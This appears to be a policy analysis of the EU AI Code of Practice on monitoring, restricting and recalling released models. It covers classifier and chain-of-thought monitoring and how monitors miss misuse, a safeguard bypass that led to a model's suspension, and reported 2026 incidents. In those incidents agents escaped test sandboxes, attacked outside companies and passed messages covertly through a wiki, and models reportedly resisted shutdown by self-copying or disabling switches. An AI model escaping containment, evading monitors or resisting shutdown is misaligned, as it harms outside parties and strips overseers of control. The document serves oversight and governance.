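A regulator would learn more from a failed test than from a pass. If a method misses behaviours that someone planted by narrow training, there is little reason to expect it to find subtler ones, and a company should not cite the method's finding nothing as evidence of safety. A pass shows only that the company's auditors can find planted behaviours of the kinds in the test.

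## Monitoring models after release under the Code

An audit before release covers the situations the auditors thought of. After release, millions of people use the model in ways nobody planned, connect it to new tools and share tricks for getting around its safeguards. The Code therefore requires signatories to keep assessing a model for as long as they offer it. It sets the purpose of this monitoring but leaves the methods largely to them.

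### Trigger points and the duty to monitor

Measure 1.2, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires a signatory to assess systemic risk "continuously" throughout the model's life. The company runs light evaluations at chosen points, monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents. If any of this reveals a cause for concern, the company must investigate further, which can mean repeating the full risk assessment. It must also adjust its safeguards to what it finds.

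The light evaluations may be automatic, and they need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The company decides what triggers them. For example, it could run a set of hacking tests every month, whenever it lets the model use much more computing power per request, or whenever it connects the model to a new tool. The Code sets no minimum frequency, so a company that tested twice a year could still call its assessment continuous. The AI Office can influence these choices mainly through the Framework, in which the company must describe and justify its trigger points.

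*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after its assessment, the operator rebuilds the collection of documents it searches, and its rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses the chatbot, because the underlying model is the same. The paper proposes more precise triggers based on measured changes, each with a deadline. The mildest changes start automatic tests within four hours, more serious ones add a human review within 48 hours, and a new capability leads to a full reassessment.

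The proposal concerns the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and a model provider usually cannot see a customer's document collection. But a signatory could write similar triggers into its Framework for the changes it controls. An official could then use dated logs to check whether the tests ran on time.

Measure 3.5 covers the monitoring itself, which must be "appropriate". It must help the company judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The company must also use its best efforts to gather information for its forecasts of when it will reach the next risk tier. Apart from giving outside evaluators access, it must do three things:

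- gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies, effects, or the tools and other means available to it;
- take into account eleven example methods;
- monitor the model inside its own products, if it has any.

The last of these duties is the firmest. OpenAI, for example, has to monitor its models as part of ChatGPT, not just study them in isolation. The duty to take the examples into account is much weaker, because a company can consider a method and decide against it.

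According to *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the March 2025 draft required providers to monitor how models were deployed, either to detect breaches of use restrictions or as part of their own products. The paper objected that this overlapped with the Act's rules for AI systems and asked that providers be free to choose their methods. The final Code mentions collecting information about breaches only as an example, but still requires providers to monitor their own products.

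The exemption for similarly safe or safer models frees providers from giving evaluators access but not from monitoring, so even a minor variant of an older model needs some monitoring of its own.

### Whether the weak methods are enough

The example methods differ mainly in who has to notice a problem.

| Who has to notice | Methods listed in Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Users and others who come forward | End-user feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; rewards for reporting flaws; dialogue with affected groups |
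| People who study the model, or its traces in public | Community evaluations and leaderboards; searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media; support for scientific studies |
| The company, from its own records | Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs; information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow; monitoring of aspects outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought |

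The methods in the first row are cheap to run and useful for harms that users notice and want to stop. They are poor at finding deliberate misuse, since someone who uses a model to write malware will not report it. Searching public sources can find the malware, but often only after somebody has used it.

The company's own records can provide much stronger evidence. If a researcher publishes a new way around a model's filters, a company that keeps logs can search them to find out how many people had already used it and what they obtained. Without logs, it could only fix the filter. Watermarks or metadata can also help trace a suspicious file to the model that produced it.

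Records of misuse show how often people break the rules and which safeguards fail, but they include only detected breaches. If a company bans half as many accounts as the year before, misuse may have fallen or its detectors may have become worse. An official would therefore want to see regular test results for the detectors alongside the number of bans.

Hidden chains of thought are useful for monitoring because only the company can read them. An agent's request and final answer may look harmless while its reasoning describes a plan to get around a permission. The company can conclude less from reasoning that shows no such plan.

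A company that runs a powerful model on its own servers would find it hard to defend monitoring it with only a feedback form and a reporting channel, even though Measure 3.5 on its own would let the company claim to have complied if it had considered all eleven methods. Appendix 3.3 requires a company that relies on a safeguard to take into account how far people have circumvented it. A company whose safety argument depends on its filters also needs some way to notice when people can reliably bypass them, because a reliable bypass would oblige it to update its Model Report.

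In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) argued more generally that a company gains little by satisfying one of the Code's detailed measures in a way that defeats its purpose, because each measure serves a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable. Campos also assumed that monitoring would include checking a company's API for people trying to build weapons.

The argument is sound, but an official would still have to establish it case by case, relying on words such as "appropriate". The Code also makes weak monitoring harder to spot, because its detailed list of required contents for a Model Report doesn't mention monitoring results, although the general duty to describe the risk analysis covers them. The first report can't include any because it is written before release. The AI Office should therefore use its right under Measure 10.1 to see key decisions about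 risk assessment, and ask each company which of the eleven methods it rejected and why.

The Office can also learn about a company's monitoring from its reports of serious incidents, which must include any patterns from that monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. If the company has no such data about a model it hosts itself, officials have good reason to ask whether its monitoring was adequate.

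### What companies do in practice

Besides collecting feedback, large developers already monitor how their models are used. A common tool is the usage classifier, a model that scores requests or answers for signs of a particular kind of misuse. The developer can use the score to block an answer, warn the user or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several such checks. OpenAI published it in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In its products, OpenAI uses classifiers to stop dangerous hacking tasks from reaching its models. Its coding tool, Codex, also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out. The second model can block the action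 or ask the user to confirm it.

The classifiers were off during the test that led to the break-in. OpenAI later found that they would have flagged the agents' outputs, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The results for auto-review are preliminary, and OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. The findings suggest that the checks can recognise an attack of this kind, but they are little help in estimating how many harmless actions the checks would flag in ordinary use.

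A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a person who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions. Companies can look for these patterns by analysing conversations in bulk. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Each group then gets a description. Staff see the descriptions of groups above a minimum size instead of individual chats.

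This is close to the privacy-preserving analysis in the Code's list. It can reveal that a new kind of fraud is spreading, or that many accounts are sending nearly identical requests. The minimum size protects individuals, but it can hide a single person asking about a biological weapon, so a company would still need classifiers for rare and severe risks.

OpenAI has the most ambitious plan. It wants to monitor its models' reasoning (their chain of thought) and actions in every workload where they have access to tools. It has already extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations of its most advanced models, and to its staff's use of coding agents. The monitors check for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security.

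OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That claim is plausible, but an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that the alert did not stop the evaluation. A regulator should therefore ask what staff did after each serious alert and how long it took them.

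The examples OpenAI gives of its expanded monitoring are mostly internal, but Measure 3.5 applies to models on the market. To judge whether the plan also satisfies that measure, the AI Office would need to know what share of customers' tool-using sessions the monitors cover. "All workloads" is a good target because an official can check it against a list of workloads, which is harder to do with a promise of "appropriate" monitoring. However, meeting it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI said it was devoting significantly more to this kind of monitoring, and a smaller signatory may not be able to do the same.

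### Why most alarms are false

As with rare hidden objectives, most alarms about rare misuse are false, even when the classifier is good. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million is harmful, so there are 100 harmful conversations. Its classifier detects 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day:

- it flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and misses 10;
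- it flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 conversations, which is about 100,000.

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, and the rest are on harmless conversations. If a human reviewer needed two minutes for each flag, the company would need more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

Now suppose the company runs a second check on the flagged conversations. It has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It confirms 90% of the 90 true flags, which leaves 81, and 0.1% of the 100,000 false ones, which leaves 100. One reviewer could read all 181 in about six hours. In general, if a conversation must fail *k* independent checks, the expected numbers are:

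true flags = 100 × 0.9ᵏ

false flags ≈ 100,000,000 × 0.001ᵏ

| Checks that must agree | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 10 |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |
| 3 | about 73 | 0.1 | 99.9% | about 27 |

Each extra check removes nearly all of the remaining false alarms, but it also loses a tenth of the remaining true ones. Missing 19 cases in 100 instead of 10 may be acceptable for minor breaches of the rules, but it may not be for help with a biological weapon.

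A company can avoid part of this trade-off by using the checks for different purposes. The first could block the answer at once, which would interrupt about one harmless conversation in a thousand but stop 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The company could then use the second to choose which conversations a person reads. Suspending an account or contacting the police should also require that person's judgement.

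The improvement depends on the checks being independent, and in practice they rarely are. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably both flag a toxicology student's homework. If the second check also flagged half of the first check's false alarms, about 50,000 would remain, and fewer than one flag in 600 would be correct. A company will do better if its second check uses different evidence, such as the account's history, the agent's actions or a probe on the model's activations. It should also measure how often both checks fail together, because multiplying their separate error rates would give too low a figure.

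An official therefore needs more than a claim that a classifier "detects 90% of misuse". The company should also report the classifier's false-alarm rate, the number of flags per day and the share that reviewers confirm. Missed cases are harder to count. A random sample of unflagged conversations would almost never contain one, since only 10 in nearly 100 million would be missed cases. The company, or preferably an outsider, would have to send realistic harmful requests through the service and count how many the classifier misses.

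By the same arithmetic, lowering the false-alarm rate would help more than raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would catch nine more harmful conversations a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove about 90,000 false flags, which would give reviewers a realistic chance of finding the harmful conversations among those flagged.

### Conversations a company cannot keep or see

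All of this assumes that the company can read its traffic. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows that only if the company has a legal ground, uses no more data than its purpose requires, and keeps the data no longer than necessary. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as health, religion and political opinions, all of which people discuss with chatbots. The AI Act leaves these rules in force.

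A signatory could not easily argue that the Code legally obliges it to log conversations, since signing is voluntary and logging is only one of the examples. Article 55 is binding but does not mention logs. Most companies would probably have to justify logging by their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of their users. That balance favours a short-lived log for detecting serious misuse over a permanent archive kept in case it becomes useful.

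Some business customers buy access on terms under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital or bank may need such terms to meet its confidentiality duties. The provider can still run a classifier while the model is answering, and could keep only a count of the flags. But it cannot search old conversations after someone discovers a new jailbreak, and it will struggle to detect a harmful project spread over several weeks. A provider that offers these terms should explain in its risk assessment what replaces the lost evidence. For example, it could vet those customers more carefully or require them to keep their own logs and search them on request.

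Monitoring is also harder when customers build their own products on a model. The provider may see requests from one business account without knowing which of the business's thousands of users sent them. If the business runs the model on its own or a cloud company's servers, the provider may see nothing. The compulsory part of Measure 3.5 covers only the provider's own products. For customers' products, the Code relies on cooperation. Its recitals encourage agreements to share information, and Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell these customers how to report serious incidents. A provider with enough bargaining power could use its contracts to make customers report misuse statistics regularly, but the Code does not require it to.

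Models that anyone can download are the hardest to monitor, because copies on other people's computers send no data back to the provider. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs recognised that commitments might need to account for the different tools available to providers that freely release their weights. The final list of methods also allows for this difference by giving hidden chains of thought as an example only for models that are not available for download. Providers of downloadable models can still search public repositories and malware, support research and invite reports, but these methods find deliberate misuse late, if at all.

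For a model whose weights are public, weak monitoring methods may well be "appropriate", because nothing stronger exists. But it would be odd if a provider could reduce its duties by giving up the ability to monitor, so the Code is better read as requiring the provider to compensate before release. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has to allow for uncertainty, and Measure 5.1 suggests offering a model through an API before releasing the weights. A few months of monitored use would show how people try to misuse the model while the provider can still decide to keep the weights private.

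Post-market monitoring ends when the model is retired from the market, which also works badly for downloadable models. A provider could presumably take down its download page and stop monitoring while thousands of copies remained in use. The AI Office could clarify in guidance that taking down the page is not enough to retire a model, at least while copies are still widely used and the provider can follow public reports about them with little effort.

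### The privacy objection

Companies raised privacy concerns during the drafting of the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that monitoring after deployment could "present significant privacy challenges" and conflict with requirements for customers in highly regulated industries. It proposed requiring providers only to receive, investigate and act on reports from the companies that build or deploy AI systems.

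The concern is serious even if it suits the companies that raised it. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and a large archive of conversations would attract hackers and lawyers. In the example above, having staff read everything the first classifier flagged would expose about 100,000 harmless conversations a day to strangers. People who knew this might stop asking about an illness, a crime committed against them or politics.

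But relying on reports would leave too much undetected. A deployer can report only what it notices, and it has a commercial reason not to look very hard. If a malicious user has a direct account with the provider, there may be no deployer. The proposal also treats monitoring as one activity, although its parts affect privacy very differently. The provider's computers have to process a conversation to answer it, so an automatic check at that moment adds little intrusion if nobody stores the result. Keeping the text for months or letting an employee read it adds much more.

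Better accuracy also protects privacy, because with two independent checks, staff would read about 100 harmless conversations a day instead of 100,000. The company could delete unflagged text quickly, log each time an employee opens a conversation, and ban using monitoring data for advertising or training. It could also answer many questions about general use through bulk analysis of the kind Anthropic describes, without anyone reading individual chats.

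Some conflict remains, because a company that deletes conversations quickly will sometimes lose evidence it later needs. The retention period should depend on the risk. A company could keep conversations flagged for biological weapons or serious hacking long enough to investigate them, and delete ordinary ones within days. Privacy is a good reason not to keep every conversation or let staff read one after a single unreliable flag, but it is a poor reason for a company that hosts its own model to monitor it only through a feedback form.

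## Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a released model

The Code already obliges signatories to restrict a released model or take it off the market when monitoring shows that it has become too dangerous. But each company decides when a risk is too high, the Code sets no deadline for acting, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### When a signatory has to stop

Measure 4.2 (Samwald et al.) lets a signatory proceed only while it judges a model's systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, the measure requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment. A restriction can be as mild as a change to the model's licence or usage rules. Because the measure also covers development, it could require a company to pause training.

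The words "as necessary" give the company some choice. If users find a way around a filter, repairing the filter may be enough. Read strictly, though, the measure bars the company from offering the model during the repair, because the company may proceed only once the risks are acceptable again. A company that wants to avoid this interruption will be tempted to conclude that the risk never became unacceptable.

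The company reaches that conclusion using criteria it wrote itself. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that a model needs much stronger safeguards if it can complete 50% of the tasks in a demanding hacking test. If outsiders have usually obtained scores ten percentage points higher than the company's own staff did, the company should act when its own tests show 40%. The margin must also allow for improvements in capabilities after the assessment and for safeguards that people may get around.

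A lax company could still set the tier so high that no model would reach it for years, although it must justify its criteria to the AI Office and describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require. These obligations work well against a company that has no good reasons for its criteria, but less well against one with plausible reasons and a high tolerance for risk, because the AI Office does not approve the criteria and the Commission can force a change only under the Act.

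The Code also does not expressly require signatories to keep the technical means of withdrawal ready or to test them, though two provisions come close. The Code's definition of loss of control includes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so every signatory has to consider whether it could shut down its own model. The security rules in Appendix 4.2 call for an internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. These rules are meant to prevent theft, but a company that had to shut a model down everywhere would need the same list.

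A company is less likely to have to withdraw a model if it releases it gradually. Measure 5.1 gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. The company could start with vetted users and admit more as monitoring shows how people use the model. Anthropic used a form of restricted access in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards. Signatories don't have to stage access, however, and staging achieves little if the company sets the dates in advance instead of waiting for evidence.

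### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can request safeguards, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall even if the company has not concluded that its model is too dangerous. *Article 93* lets the Commission request steps towards compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission therefore has to evaluate a model before requesting better safeguards against a systemic risk. The power to request a recall has no such condition, so on the wording alone the Commission could request a recall with less preparation than it would need to request a new filter. In practice it would probably want an evaluation anyway, because the EU courts would expect evidence that such a drastic measure was proportionate.

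The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) later set detailed rules, which let officials request the model's weights and as much access as the provider's employees have.

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider that wants to avoid a withdrawal can offer its own safeguards during this dialogue, and the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action.

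The provider also has a right to be heard. Article 94, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, gives model providers the procedural rights in *Article 18* (2019) of the EU's market surveillance regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

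The July regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission may keep a model off the market based on a finding of infringement that looks justified at first sight (prima facie). The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

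A provider might challenge this power in court because neither of the two articles under which the Commission adopted the regulation mentions an emergency ban. Those articles let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to have a model restricted or withdrawn, so the regulation only lets it use an existing power faster. That answer is reasonable, but an express power in the Act would be more secure.

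According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, national market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build on a model may lodge complaints. If a majority of the scientific panel supports an alert about a model, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93.

Formal action will probably be rare. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. The Commission also cannot itself switch off a model. It can fine a provider that ignores a request, but under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

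### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government moved much faster in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and received an export control directive covering both models on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing them, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2026).

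The government's directive restricted access but did not bar Americans. Anthropic cut off all users worldwide to comply, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The legal basis was export control, which Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) attributed to the Commerce Department. Anthropic said the directive cited "national security authorities" but gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic's public account does not name a statute. The order did not rest on the company's contracts with its users or on the AI Act, and the EU had no formal role in the decision that cost European customers access to the models.

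Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, which limited the damage. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 days and warned businesses not to expect everything to work as before. Because the models had been out for only three days, few customers could have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would have done far more harm.

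According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company also said nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak.

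If those tests were accurate, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop people using this technique, because weaker models that could do the same work remained available. The government may also have worried that one way around Fable's safeguards could lead to others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and those safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. It is hard to judge whether the suspension was proportionate without knowing the government's reasons.

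Anthropic trained a new classifier and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

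Anthropic considered the bypass minor, so it would probably not have withdrawn Fable 5 under its own criteria. That could mean companies are too slow to act, or that a government with little evidence acted too quickly. Either way, the company and the government had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic made the same point afterwards and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on four questions:

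- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

A signatory could write these scores into its Framework and specify which result would lead it to restrict a model. Officials could then check the signatory's decision against a rule it had set in advance. An outside evaluator should still do the scoring, because a company that stands to lose sales has a reason to score a bypass too low.

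The case also shows the value of precise controls. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, although foreigners would still have lost access to the models. To respond to a safety problem, a company would more often need to block a type of request, disable a tool or suspend certain accounts. A company whose only option is to turn the whole model off has a strong reason to delay.

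### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to the model. A company that publishes its weights gives up that control.

| Action | Model on the provider's servers | Weights people have already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Block a dangerous user | The provider suspends the account | The provider often does not know who the user is |
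| Repair a safeguard | The provider installs a new filter for everyone | Users can ignore the update or remove the safeguard |
| Restore an earlier version | The provider redirects requests to it | Users can keep running the newer one |
| End all use | The provider stops running the model | The provider can only stop offering new downloads |

An earlier version is a useful fallback only if the provider has kept it in working order and it does not have the same fault. Downloaded weights cannot be recalled in the ordinary sense, but removing the official download page and asking other sites to remove their copies would slow the model's spread. The provider could also change the licence for new users, though a criminal would ignore it.

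The Commission could still request these steps under Article 93, but it could hardly fine a provider for failing to do the impossible and retrieve every copy. It would have a stronger argument that the provider should not have released the weights. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from a model's use, and a provider can foresee at release that it will have no later remedy.

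A control duty for these models therefore has to apply mainly before release. The Code supports this reading. It lists harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that contribute to systemic risk. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to suit the company's release strategy and to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, further training with which a user could stop a model refusing dangerous requests. Measure 4.2 also applies when a company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, which matters most when the company will not be able to correct a mistake.

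Staged release is one way to meet such a duty. While the provider hosts the model, it can observe how users try to get around the filters, but those users cannot remove the filters or retrain the model freely. A trial period without incidents is therefore weak evidence of what people could do with the weights.

Tests before release can cover this gap. The provider, or preferably an outside evaluator, would fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, give it the best available tools and measure what it could do. If that copy gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the provider should keep the weights private, even if the original model refused reliably. The evaluators would need a reasonable budget, since a test with a few hours of fine-tuning could miss what a determined group would achieve in a month. The provider must also leave a safety margin for better fine-tuning methods that appear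 later.

Publishing one model's weights can also change what other companies must do. Under Commitment 6, a signatory must protect a model against theft only until it publishes the weights, and it need not protect a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This makes sense, because thieves gain little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. But it also means that a single careless release would remove this duty for every weaker model.

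The Fable 5 case shows an advantage of published weights. A European hospital running its own copy of a model would not have lost it because of an order from Washington. But regulators could not recall a criminal's copy either, so they cannot have both reliable recall and guaranteed access for the same weights. The sensible course is to reserve the strictest tests for models whose misuse could cause mass harm, and to let providers publish the weights of the rest.

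### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a more explicit duty of control. They introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In June, Moran had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

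The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graduated scheme in which a company might first slow the system down, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version.

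The department could also order a company to act after a "covered incident". The bill counts four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
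- loss of control, such as a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. After 30 days, the maximum penalty for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion would exceed the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover.

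The bill's definitions leave gaps. Covered incidents exclude anything that happens during "structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began as an internal test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped the test environment, but a bill written in response to such cases should not leave this in doubt. The bypass of Fable 5 would probably not count as an incident, because the definition covers what a system does against its developer's or operator's wishes, not people misusing it. The bill also applies only to companies that offer access through a hosted service or something similar, so it would probably not cover a company that only published weights.

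Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that supports the American bill, told Computer Weekly that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would ensure that they can. The Code has much the same gap as current law, because Measure 4.2 specifies when a company should withdraw a model but does not ensure that the company is able to do so.

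One objection to shutting down a model is that businesses and public services may come to depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a shutdown could interrupt companies' work. If a hospital used a model to sort emergency calls, turning it off without a replacement could cost lives. The bill directs the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. But an emergency order need only be "proportionate" to the incident, and the bill does not require anyone to have a working backup. The risk of disruption is a good reason to rehearse switching to another model, but not to leave a company unable to stop a dangerous one.

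Governments could also misuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Other governments have become wary of Washington's influence over American models used abroad, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article republished by Ted Lieu's office.

The bill provides some protection. The department must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and report each order to Congress, and the company may challenge an order in court. But a company that asks the department to reconsider must obey the order in the meantime, and if the department does not answer within five days, the request fails.

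The Fable 5 suspension makes this objection hard to dismiss, but the government imposed it without the bill, using existing powers that had no published list of qualifying incidents. The bill's process would be clearer, but it would not replace those powers, so an administration could still choose the less transparent route. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring written reasons and a quick decision by a judge.

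Finally, the switch might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that advanced models can try to resist by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that developers have already caught models trying all three. A switch is more likely to work if it runs on separate hardware and uses credentials the model cannot access. Even then, it stops only the copies the company knows about. The bill would not require anyone to test the switch against a model trying to defeat it, and the shutdown standards the department would publish under the bill would be voluntary. Without such tests, a company could truthfully report that it had a kill switch and discover only in an emergency that the switch did not work.

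## The 2026 agent incidents and the AI Office's first information requests

A company can switch off a system only if it knows something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. Both companies were testing their models internally, where it is least clear that the AI Act applies. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect days later, and these incidents were among the first it had to deal with.

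### The incidents

The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. The agents should have been isolated from one another and from the internet, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early coverage, such as The Next Web's, reported that the agents were trying to steal the evaluation's hidden answers, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. On either account, agents attacked a real company for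 a test score, so the evaluation itself created a risk.

One of the two models that powered the agents was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI never released and considered chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The breaches Anthropic disclosed on 30 July involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the tests, so the models had real internet access when they should have been in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Checking the connection beforehand would probably have prevented these breaches, whereas OpenAI's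 agents got past barriers that were in place.

More cases came to light in September. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. In May, OpenAI's models had also left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. Because the incidents involved both OpenAI and Google models, one company's carelessness cannot explain all of them.

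### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Companies have a good argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model's release, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exception. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. He considers it unsettled how the AI Office could use its powers on an unreleased model.

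The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

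Parts of the Act support this reading. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The European Commission also points out that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Neither provision would make much sense if the duties began only at release.

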